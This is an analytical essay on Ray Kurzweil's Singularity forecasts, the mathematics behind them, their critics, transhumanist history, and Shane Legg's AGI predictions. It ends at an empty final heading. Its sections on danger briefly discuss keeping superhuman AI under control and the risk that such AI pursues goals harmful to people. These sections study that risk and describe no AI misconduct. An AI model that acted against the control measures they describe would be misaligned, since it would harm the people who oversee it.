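# Ray Kurzweil's influence on AI forecasting, transhumanism and technology leaders

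## The word "Singularity" and the law of accelerating returns, 1958 to 2005

Ray Kurzweil, born in 1948, is an American inventor and author who forecasts that machines will match human intelligence by 2029 and that a "Singularity", a period of technological change so fast that it breaks with all earlier history, will come in 2045. He worked on text and speech recognition and on musical synthesisers, and he founded Kurzweil Computer Products in 1974. He set out his forecasts in four of his books: *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). His dates have barely changed, and in 2024 he still expected AI to pass human intelligence by the end of the decade and the Singularity to come by 2045.

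Kurzweil's forecasting grew out of his work as an inventor. In the 1970s he came to think that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and he began to model how quickly processors, memory and communications improved so that he could design for parts that were not yet available.

### How the word changed its meaning

The mathematician John von Neumann used the term "singularity" before Kurzweil did, in a conversation that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased in 1958. According to Ulam, the accelerating pace of technology and of changes in how people live seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Ulam's paraphrase does not mention machines more intelligent than people.

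In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the century. He also attached the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Kurzweil quotes Good's passage in his 2005 book but ends the quotation before this condition.

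Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word "Singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, first in his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* and then in a paper for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). The paper defined the Singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded" because something smarter than a human is driving events. Vinge listed four ways this could happen: computers could become conscious, networks could become conscious, interfaces could become so intimate that their users count as superhuman, or biological methods could improve the brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity, and remarked that von Neumann seemed to have had only ordinary progress in mind.

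*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) returned the emphasis from minds to the speed of change. It describes the Singularity as change so rapid and profound that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". By 2005 Kurzweil was describing a future period in which people merge with their technology, whereas Vinge had described an event. Kurzweil grants that this is not a singularity in the mathematical sense, because growth rates stay finite. In his account, the change looks like a break only to people who have not enhanced their own minds.

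Kurzweil also disagrees with Vinge about how much people can foresee. Vinge wrote that science-fiction authors felt "an opaque wall across the future", because honest extrapolation now ended in the unknowable. Kurzweil admits that he finds it hard to see past the Singularity, but maintains that people can think abstractly well enough to make meaningful statements about life after it. Much of his 2005 book consists of such statements.

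By 2007 the different meanings of "Singularity" had become so mixed that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky complained of "Singularity paste". In an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), he distinguished three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a bolder one.

The core claim of Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, is that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. Its strong claim is that the change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which a forecaster can date the arrival of AI with fair precision. Vinge's school, the event horizon, holds that minds above the human level will make the future different in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as those minds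 to know what they would do. Yudkowsky put himself with Good in the school of the intelligence explosion, whose core claim is that minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress starts to run at the speed of transistors.

Yudkowsky thought the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099 assumes that the world after that point is predictable and that the new minds will not speed up progress.

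This affects Kurzweil's 2045 date more than his 2029 date, which comes before there is any superhuman AI to upset the trend. 2045 is sixteen years later, yet his curve for computing power does not bend at 2029. Kurzweil knows the runaway argument. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, for whom a year would be like a millennium. But he thinks machine intelligence allows the old trend to continue, because unaided humans would at some point be too slow to keep technology accelerating. In Good's account, machine intelligence breaks the trend, so he and Kurzweil cannot both be right about the 2030s.

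The evidence that Kurzweil did more than Vinge or Good to spread the word "Singularity" comes mostly from how other people introduce him. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* calls his writings the best-known expression of the idea and the 2005 book a best-seller, but notes that his Singularity is vaguer than the older one. In *TIME's report on our robotic future*, The Week relayed a TIME magazine profile of Kurzweil, with 2045 in the subheading. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), his reply to a sceptical article by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the editors presented him as "the leading proponent" of the Singularity. *The Prophet*, The New Republic's review of his 2024 book, dates the prediction to 2005, although others had made it earlier. These descriptions don't measure readership, and Vinge's paper had its own audience, but they do show that journalists associated the Singularity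 mainly with Kurzweil.

### How the law works

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's explanation of why technology should speed up. He argues that any evolutionary process uses the methods produced by one stage to create the next. For example, engineers design new chips with software that runs on the last generation of chips, so each generation arrives sooner or improves by more. Spending creates a second feedback loop, because people spend more on developing computing as it becomes more cost-effective, and this increases the rate of growth itself. He sees biological evolution as one such process, which technology continues by faster means.

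The law of accelerating returns does not depend on any single technique improving forever. Kurzweil calls each technique a paradigm and says its progress follows an S-curve, starting slowly, rising rapidly and levelling off as the method exhausts its potential. Another paradigm then takes over. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is one of these S-curves, and in 2001 he expected it to end no later than 2019. He counted it as the fifth paradigm in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He thought the sixth would be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

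Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers, from the machines of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of the late 1990s. For each he worked out price-performance, the number of calculations per second (cps) that $1,000 buys in constant dollars. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's line bends upwards because the doubling time shortened, from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years until 1966 and about one year by the time he wrote. Most of the chart predates the integrated circuit, which supports his case by showing that the trend was not specific to the chip industry.

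The broader claim, that the overall pace of progress doubles every decade, has much weaker support than the growth in calculations per dollar, because nobody has a unit for measuring progress in general. Kurzweil derives his best-known number from this claim, predicting that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The arithmetic works if each decade is counted at its closing rate: ten years at twice the 2000 rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, for a total of 20,460 years.

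### The mathematics

Kurzweil gives the algebra in the appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be the power of computing per unit cost, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t time. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Because W grows in proportion to its own size, it grows exponentially, with W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), and so does V. This is ordinary Moore's-law growth, with a constant doubling time.

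To make the doubling time shrink, Kurzweil brings in N, the resources people spend on computation, and lets these grow exponentially too: N = c₃e^(c₄t). New knowledge now depends on how much computing the world runs in total, so dW/dt = c₂NV, which becomes

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

Dividing by W and integrating gives

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

The exponent now contains an exponential, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially. This double exponential growth becomes enormous but is still finite at any given date.

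The 2001 essay contains an earlier attempt at the same derivation, with an error that the 2005 version corrects. The formula printed in the essay is V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc×t))^(Cd×t). Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this simplifies to Ca × Cb^(Cc×Cd×t²), an exponential of t squared. Its growth rate rises linearly, not exponentially, so it is not the double exponential Kurzweil calls it.

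Both versions assume that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much people already know. Kurzweil calls his set-up conservative because innovations such as a better circuit type and a better processor design multiply each other's effects instead of adding up. He does not consider that discoveries might get harder to make. The result depends heavily on this assumption, as the more general equation dW/dt = W^a shows. Growth is exponential if a equals 1 and only polynomial if a is below 1. If a is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and W reaches infinity at a finite date T, rising in proportion to (T − t)^(−1/(a−1)), which is a singularity in the strict sense of the word. For a = 2 and a starting value of 1, that happens at t = 1.

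Kurzweil rejects the model in which knowledge, W, becomes infinite. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and he says the data so far match a double exponential. He accepts that network effects add to growth, but he values a network of n members at n log n, rather than the n² proposed by Ethernet inventor Bob Metcalfe. This gives dW/dt = W + W ln W, whose solution is also a double exponential and therefore has no mathematical singularity.

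### The fitted curve

For the twentieth-century machines Kurzweil fits this formula, with S the calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6.00 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Working it through gives the following values.

| Year | cps per $1,000 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 1.2 times | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 1.4 times | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 1.8 times | 1.2 years |
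| 2023 | 10^16 | 2.1 times | 11 months |
| 2045 | 10^24.4 | 2.7 times | 8 months |
| 2049 | 10^26 | 2.9 times | 8 months |

The formula is a true double exponential, but it is hard to reconcile with the derivation. If the two are the same equation, then c₄, the growth rate of spending on computation, has to be ln 3.4 divided by 100, or 1.2 percent a year. At that rate spending takes 57 years to double, yet Kurzweil describes an industry that grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in yearly revenue by 2005. The model therefore explains the shape of the curve but not its numbers, which come from fitting. In the 2001 version, Kurzweil also switches to counting a simpler operation from 2000 onwards, of the kind neural networks use, which he takes to be at least a hundred times cheaper. He estimates that this gains about six years.

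To predict a date for AI from computers' calculations per second (cps), Kurzweil had to estimate the brain's capacity in the same unit, as the roboticist Hans Moravec had before him. In 2001 he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^3 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 cps. In 2005 he used 10^16 cps, for software that reproduces what each brain region does without copying every cell. Simulating each neuron's behaviour in detail would take about 10^19 cps.

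On Kurzweil's curve, either of the lower figures means that $1,000 buys hardware equivalent to a brain in about 2023. Raising the estimate a thousandfold, to 10^19, delays the date only to 2031, so arguing that Kurzweil underestimates the brain by a few orders of magnitude does little to change his forecast. Critics have to dispute the curve itself or the step from hardware to intelligence.

### Why 2029, and why 2045

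Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for a mind, and he expected the software of intelligence to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain. By his account in 2005, the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, and working models existed for a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. From this he expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and, by 2029, a machine that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell it from a person in conversation. He also mentioned another route, training large neural networks and letting them read the world's books and journals, but he found copying the brain more compelling.

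Kurzweil has no curve for software like the one he has for hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by a group that studies AI forecasts, notes that he shows brain science moving fast in some sense but doesn't measure its progress in years or against that of hardware. His formula therefore yields 2023 but not 2029, and the gap of about six years between them is a judgement. It is not an arbitrary one, and Vinge too had expected the software to arrive after the hardware.

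Kurzweil bases the 2045 date on an estimate of how much computing power the world will add each year, which AI Impacts summarizes from his book. In the early 2030s, he predicts, $1,000 will buy at least 10^17 calculations per second (cps) and the world will spend $10^12 a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add 10^26 cps. That equals his estimate for ten billion human brains, at 10^16 cps each. Kurzweil does not count this as the Singularity because it is not yet a profound expansion of intelligence. He places the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when he expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 cps and a year's production to exceed all human intelligence by a factor of a billion.

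AI Impacts finds no reason in the book why machine intelligence equal to humanity's in the early 2030s should fail to disrupt the world when a billionfold excess would succeed, and there does not seem to be one. On the appendix curve, with the same trillion dollars a year, a thousandfold excess would arrive in about 2034. The book's figures also disagree slightly, since the fitted curve is still short of 10^26 by a factor of forty in 2045 and reaches it only in 2049. Four years is a small error in a forecast of this kind. The freedom to pick the threshold is a bigger problem, and it makes the 2045 prediction much weaker than the 2029 one, which is at least tied to something a machine must do.

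### Limits and milestones

An old objection to exponential forecasts is that growth runs out of resources, as when rabbits reach a new continent and multiply until the food is gone. Kurzweil replies that the law of accelerating returns draws on two relatively unbounded resources, the growing power of the tools themselves and the variety of a changing environment, which in technology means human ingenuity and shifting markets. Matter and energy limit computation, but by his models civilisation will not get near that limit this century.

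The physicist Theodore Modis, who had reviewed the 2005 book for a forecasting journal, thinks the ceiling is much closer. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, uses the logistic equation, in which growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to what is left to grow. Early logistic growth is almost impossible to tell from exponential growth. The two curves differ visibly, by about 15 percent, once the process reaches 13 percent of its final level, when only a sevenfold increase remains. From US oil production, transistor counts and world population, he concludes that a trend that has begun to transform society can grow further by at most a factor of about 14, whereas Kurzweil's trend needs a factor of 10^15 between 2000 and 2045.

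Kurzweil argues that each new paradigm brings an S-curve with a higher ceiling than the one before. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves is itself bounded by a larger S-curve, which also saturates. That is fair as mathematics, and Kurzweil concedes that his exponentials must flatten eventually. They disagree about when, and Modis's own examples weaken his case. He fits one S-curve to world population from 1900 to 2009 and finds it already flattening. He fits another to the data since the time of Christ and gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700, give or take 75 percent. The same population can appear near its limit or barely started, depending on the period chosen, so knowing that a limit exists does little to help a forecaster predict the next forty years.

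Kurzweil sets the computing data in a longer history by plotting milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The graph shows the time to the next event against the time before the present, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall on a nearly straight line. Another complaint is that anyone can get such a line by picking the right events. Kurzweil anticipated this and combined fifteen lists by other people, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The combined points formed a similar but thicker line. He also cites Modis, who had merged the entries into 28 "canonical milestones" with the same result.

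That refutes the charge that Kurzweil chose the events to suit himself, but it does less to rule out a bias shared by everyone who makes such lists. The people who compiled the fifteen lists knew the last few centuries in detail and the Cambrian hardly at all, so they would naturally name more turning points closer to the present. Modis, whose own work supplied two of the lists, came to distrust the extrapolation for another reason. He calculated that if the exponential pattern held, the year 2025 would have to contain more milestones than the whole twentieth century, and in 2012 he already considered such events overdue.

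## Kurzweil's place in transhumanism, from the Extropians to 2026

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. It had an organised following for about a decade before Kurzweil became one of its best-known authors. The biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word in 1927, and Max More, a British immigrant to California, wrote its first modern definition. More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine, named for the opposite of entropy, in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) is an insider's account, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. He suggests that the Extropians' email list mattered more than their conferences because many people first encountered transhumanist views there.

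The Extropians already knew about mind uploading, the idea of scanning a person's brain in fine detail, reconstructing its network of neurons and running a model of that network on a powerful computer, with memory and personality intact. Moravec had explored the idea in his book *Mind Children* in the late 1980s. He also gave the keynote speech at the first Extropian conference in 1994. According to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, he spoke there about how robots would inevitably supersede people.

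The Extropians were also familiar with the idea of the Singularity. One of them, Mark Plus, coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for a believer in the concept, and Yudkowsky later used the word for people who work to bring the Singularity about. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* collected comments from thirteen people, and Vinge himself then debated the idea on their mailing list for two weeks in September 1998.

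Kurzweil was not the first to date the singularity, either. *Nanotechnology*, a mailing-list post from November 1996, put it at about 2025 using a short calculation. It estimated the human brain at 10^17 operations per second and computers at 10^12. Closing that gap takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years at 18 months each. The post then assumed that once computers do the research themselves, each doubling takes half as long as the last. The doubling times of 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on add up to three years, at which point computing power is infinite. This is hyperbolic growth, which Kurzweil rejects.

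### How the Extropians received him

On 24 February 2001 Hal Finney, a regular on the list, told the other members about Kurzweil's new website and its long essay, a summary of the book that became *The Singularity Is Near*. Finney said he did not have the $40 trillion that the essay promises readers at the start, "but it's a pretty good essay anyway". Michael Butler, in *Stand-Ins* (2001), replied only about the site's animated characters, which he found fidgety and, when they stopped smiling, creepy. J. R. Molloy, in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page* (2001), posted the entire text to the list in case it vanished from the internet. The reactions were friendly, but none of the three men treated the ideas as new.

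Three days later another member, Jim Fehlinger, reported in *Kurzweil has street cred, it seems* (2001) that the essay had impressed a friend who had ignored all his earlier material. The friend had once operated Kurzweil's text-recognition machines and respected him as an engineer. Fehlinger had lent out Kurzweil's and Moravec's books in 1999 to a tepid response, and had failed completely to interest anyone in Yudkowsky's essays. He thought Kurzweil was becoming "the most publicly visible of the pro-technologists", though by no means the only clever person working on the subject.

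Fehlinger's one reservation was about the graphs. Kurzweil had pointed out in a speech that the Great Depression was barely a glitch in the long-run growth of the American economy. Fehlinger found it appalling that so much suffering could barely show on a graph. If machine intelligence came to far exceed human intelligence, he wrote, a war that killed 99 percent of humanity might look like a glitch too.

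Bostrom ranks Kurzweil similarly. He credits Moravec's *Robot* and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, both from 1999, with bringing existing ideas to "a wider audience", and Kurzweil with documenting exponential growth in technologies other than computer chips. He traces the idea of the Singularity to von Neumann, Good and Vinge. His history came out in April 2005, months before Kurzweil's most influential book, so it probably understates how many people Kurzweil would reach. Bostrom's own association had about 3,000 members at the time.

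Kurzweil spoke at the Extropians' fifth conference. In a published dialogue, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), he called More one of the earliest pioneers in exploring transhumanism and the acceleration of technology. Kurzweil brought the movement a set of graphs, a fixed schedule of predictions that anyone could check, and readers from outside its mailing lists.

### Merger, identity and longer lives

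Kurzweil disagrees with Moravec about what happens to people. In his 2001 essay, he argued that machine intelligence would derive from biological brains and still represent human civilisation. To people who chose to stay unenhanced, the new minds would look like "transcendent servants", and would need only a trivial part of their power to look after those people.

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil expects people in the 2030s to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain responsible for abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. The non-biological part of a mind would then have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and by 2045 people would have extended their minds millions of times over. He therefore sees AI as "an extension of ourselves" rather than a competitor.

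Kurzweil holds that a person would still exist even if the brain they were born with supplied less than a thousandth of their thinking. He calls his position patternism. The particles in a body change all the time, but the pattern they form lasts, much as a stream keeps its shape while the water moves through it. In his view, the pattern can pass to another material, and someone whose neurons were replaced one at a time with artificial equivalents would never notice a moment when they stopped existing.

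Copying a person poses a problem for this view, as Kurzweil pointed out in 2001. Suppose someone scans his brain while he sleeps and runs the result on a computer. The copy will insist that it is Ray Kurzweil, but the original, when he wakes, will not agree that his body is no longer needed. Yet gradual replacement ends with the same machine as scanning a person and then destroying the original, and it is hard to say why a person would survive the first process but not the second. Kurzweil treats this as an open puzzle. Bostrom notes that transhumanists disagree about whether the original person survives an upload.

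Kurzweil also wrote health books to help readers live long enough to benefit from the technologies he predicted, including *Fantastic Voyage* and *Transcend* with the physician Terry Grossman. Their plan is a series of bridges, in which present-day medicine and careful habits keep the reader alive until biotechnology can slow ageing, and biotechnology keeps the reader alive until tiny robots can repair the body from inside.

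Kurzweil now expects "longevity escape velocity" around 2032, when medicine would add at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes (Gefen, 2026, *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*). People would still die of accidents, violence and infections, but their expected remaining years would stop shrinking. He bases this forecast on AI's ability to search millions of molecules and simulate biological processes that laboratories now test slowly by hand.

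According to Gefen, scientists are intrigued but far from convinced. Most of the relevant work is still in cells, animals or small preliminary human studies, and much of it targets particular diseases of old age rather than ageing in general. Kurzweil can show that the inputs to medicine are getting cheaper, with the cost of sequencing a human genome down by about 99.997 percent, but he has no comparable trend for years of life gained. Testing whether a drug makes old people live longer means waiting for them to get older, so six years is not much time unless simulation can replace most of that waiting.

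Kurzweil places longer life and the merger of humans with machines within a history of the universe in six epochs, each building on the information processing of the one before. Physics and chemistry came first, followed by life, brains and human technology. He expects the fifth epoch, the merger, to begin when a machine passes the Turing test. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", which is arranged to compute as densely as possible.

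### Dates within the forecaster's lifetime

Kurzweil would be 81 in 2029, 84 in 2032 and 97 in 2045. Critics suspect that such forecasts are influenced by the forecaster's own lifespan. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted mind uploading and found that each expected it at about the time they turned seventy. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine generalised this into the "Maes-Garreau law", named after Maes and the writer Joel Garreau, according to which favourable predictions tend to fall on the latest date that the forecaster could live to see.

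Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of these, and compared the predicted date with the expected year of death. Only 12 of the 55 (22 percent) fell within five years of it. That is good evidence against the law as a general habit, but their version is stricter than the underlying suspicion of wishful thinking, because a forecaster who expects AI to rescue them ten years before they would die may be just as wishful as one who expects it in their final year.

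They did find that many predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of 62 by experts and 13 of 33 by non-experts. Predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Kurzweil doesn't fit it well. In 1999 he gave 2029 as his date, thirty years ahead, and he kept to it in 2005 and 2024, whereas someone who always expects AI in twenty years has to keep moving the date.

An average over 55 forecasters cannot rule out wishful thinking in any one of them, and Kurzweil's health books make clear that he wants to live to see the future he predicts. That desire does not make his dates wrong, however. Armstrong and Sotala more usefully object that arguments from computing power hold only if steady work can produce AI without new insight, which forecasters often fail to justify. The two count Kurzweil among the few who build models and make interim predictions that others can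 check, but they also consider his own expertise the main evidence for his broad law of progress.

### The dispute over danger

In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He argued that people should give up some lines of work in AI, nanotechnology and genetics because the eventual risks were too great. It was the best-known warning of the period, and by his own account Joy's unease began the day he met Kurzweil in 1998.

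Event organisers often paired Joy and Kurzweil as pessimist and optimist. Kurzweil writes in the essay that Molloy reposted that he usually ended up defending Joy's view that the dangerous technologies were feasible. When a Nobel laureate on one panel said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that it would take a hundred years of progress at the current rate. But he assumed that the rate doubles every decade, so that much progress would take only 25 calendar years, or until about 2026. In his 2024 book he expects nanotechnology to mature in the 2030s.

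Kurzweil rejected Joy's remedy of broad relinquishment, arguing that it would give up cures along with weapons, take a police state to enforce, and leave the work to people who ignored the ban. He accepted narrow restrictions, such as a rule against machines that can replicate in the natural environment, and otherwise relied on defences. He cited computer viruses, which defenders have kept at the level of a nuisance. The comparison is not very reassuring, since defenders can lose to a computer virus many times and recover, but might not recover from a single engineered pathogen. Kurzweil replied that deadlier threats would also draw a far more serious response.

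Defences of this kind depend on the defender being at least as capable as the threat, which would not be true against superhuman AI. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, later MIRI, in 2000 to hasten such AI. Within about eight months he began to worry that great intelligence would not make a machine benevolent, and he turned to the problem of giving it goals that are good for people. He argued that simple rules would have deadly unintended consequences. In 2002 Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for outcomes that would destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently cripple its potential, and he ranked superintelligence high on his list of causes.

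Both men think the outcome depends on what people do beforehand. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) complained that Kurzweil's view did not allow for this. Saying that an action would improve the chances of a good Singularity implies that the Singularity could go badly without it, and Yudkowsky wrote that Kurzweil saw every such admission as a weakness in his case. Kurzweil, he wrote, believed "in the inevitability of his curves, not in activism". Yudkowsky still considered him a net benefit, because readers who searched for "Singularity" might find the Institute.

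This is one side's account of some conversations, and Yudkowsky wrote it in annoyance. Four years later Kurzweil helped start the Singularity Summit with Yudkowsky's institute, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he could not see the point of activism. But the two men did disagree on substance. In 2005 Kurzweil conceded that there could be no absolute protection against an AI more intelligent than its makers. His best hope was that a free market, where users have to accept each step, would build human values into the technology as it developed.

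Kurzweil's deeper answer is that if people and AI merge, there is no separate party to fear. But he expects AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, and the link between brain and cloud only in the 2030s. For some years, then, superhuman machines would exist alongside unenhanced people, and this is the period that worries Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Even a brain link would remove the danger only if the machine half of the mind shared the human half's goals.

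In the 2024 book, Kurzweil is more openly worried than Yudkowsky had described him. He writes in the introduction that if people fail to meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges, "our very survival is in question". He grants that AI, biotechnology or nanotechnology could cause an existential catastrophe, but considers the approaches to preventing one very promising. His two examples there are a pandemic and a chain reaction of self-replicating machines. Joy had listed both in 2000, and neither is an AI that pursues its own goals.

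### Trend and destiny

According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil claims that his law proves the Singularity is "not just likely but inevitable". In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) distinguish people who think a transformation by AI is probable from people who think it is certain, and regard Kurzweil as the most ambitious and influential defender of certainty. They trace his argument from a trend in computer hardware, which he extends back to the Big Bang as a growth of order. He then calls that growth the purpose of the universe and the Singularity our "destiny". Treating the trend as a purpose lets him avoid having to show that it will continue, even though trends can stop.

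Fisher and Severini also recall an awkward predecessor to Kurzweil. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal extraction, extended it to human thought, and predicted that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. Nothing suggests that Kurzweil took the idea from Adams, but the case shows how easily people can turn a real trend in one industry into a law of history with a predicted date.

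In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom tried to avoid relying on such laws. He rejected Kurzweil's and Vinge's arguments and used surveys of experts, who mostly expected human-level AI by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini suspect that Kurzweil's thinking had influenced the respondents. About 68 percent of them came from conferences run by the people who made the survey, and only 31 percent of those asked in the more recent survey replied. That is a good reason to doubt that the survey represents the field, but nobody asked the respondents where their dates came from, so Kurzweil's influence on them remains a guess.

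Yudkowsky had said that Kurzweil's worldview left people nothing to do. Kurzweil's 2024 warning about survival answers that part of the criticism, because it treats a good outcome as something people still have to secure. But he also treats the Singularity's arrival as settled, and the warning doesn't support that certainty.

Critics were comparing belief in the Singularity to religion before Kurzweil became famous. By January 2002 the sociologist James Hughes had described the Extropians' Singularity as a form of "millennial apocalyptic", a term Yudkowsky rejected as prejudicial in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002). The phrase "the rapture for nerds" comes from the novelist Ken MacLeod, and in 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called the Singularity a religious rather than a scientific vision. Kurzweil's sixth epoch also resembles the ideas of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a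 Jesuit who thought evolution was heading towards a global consciousness. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that ideas of that kind had not caught on among transhumanists.

Kurzweil replies that he was not looking for a substitute faith. He says he began studying trends to time his inventions and drew his conclusions from the data. That is a fair defence of the price-performance chart, which can be judged on its numbers whatever he hopes for, but not of the sixth epoch, for which there are no data. Kurzweil does not entirely reject the comparison with religion. Asked in a documentary about his life whether God exists, he answered "Not yet", and his 2005 book describes evolution as moving towards what people have meant by God without ever quite getting there.

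## Larry Page, Google, DeepMind and other technology leaders, 2006 to 2026

Many technology leaders talk about exponential progress, merging with machines or the Singularity. This is poor evidence that they got their ideas from Kurzweil, because Good, Vinge, Moravec and the Extropians held most of them first. The best evidence is a leader's own statement that Kurzweil changed their mind. Hiring Kurzweil or investing in his projects is weaker evidence, because it shows that a leader valued him but not that he changed the leader's beliefs.

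Shane Legg is the clearest case by this standard. He is a New Zealander who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and is now chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind.

### Shane Legg's forecast

In the 2023 interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg how he had predicted human-level AI for the 2020s before neural networks took off. Legg answered that he formed his beliefs around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took from the book the claims that computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades.

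Legg reasoned that as computing and data become plentiful, an algorithm that keeps improving with more of both becomes more valuable. This gives people a growing incentive to look for one, and he thought they would very likely succeed. A better algorithm then makes computing and data worth more, which attracts more investment. He extrapolated from the trends that during the 2020s researchers should be able to train models on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected this to lead eventually to AGI. By 2023 he thought the field could train models on that much data.

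The weakest part of Kurzweil's case was the step from hardware to intelligence, for which he relied mainly on copying the brain. Legg instead expected researchers to find a general learning method because it would be so valuable. Large language models arrived much as he had imagined. Legg took the two trends from Kurzweil, but he seems to have worked out for himself that they would lead to AGI.

Legg's old blog supports his account of what influenced him twenty years earlier, which he could have misremembered. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He still considered 2025 the most likely year, but his average estimate was 2028 because he gave the 2030s enough probability to raise it. He was 90 percent confident that AGI would come between 2018 and 2036.

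In the same post, Legg wrote that he had always been a bit sceptical of Kurzweil's claim that computing power was growing double-exponentially. After plotting the fastest supercomputers of the past fifty years, he saw some evidence of such growth but doubted that it would last much longer. He predicted a machine capable of about 10^18 operations per second by 2020, which was about two years too early. He thought hardware was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. He expected machine learning to produce a working substitute for the brain's cortex within ten years, probably before neuroscientists understood the original.

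One reader, Carl Shulman, objected to the 90 percent. He wrote that if equally capable people disagreed, Legg needed to explain why, and named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as someone who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg replied. Shulman had a point, since Legg himself later allowed much more room for delay than he had in 2009. When an interviewer asked him in 2011 for the years by which he would give AGI a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance, he answered 2018, 2028 and 2050, which left a one-in-ten chance of AGI arriving after 2050.

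Legg's central date has stayed the same. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he guessed that "minimal AGI" was about two years away. He means an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which is also how he had defined AGI to Patel. He would test a system on thousands of tasks for which typical human performance is known. If it passed them all, a team with full access to its workings would spend a month or two looking for an ordinary mental task that it fails. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he expects full AGI, which would match even the most exceptional human thinking, three to six years after minimal AGI.

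Legg's forecast of 2028 and Kurzweil's of 2029 are only a year apart, but they should not count as independent, since Kurzweil's helped lead Legg to his.

### The Singularity Summit and DeepMind

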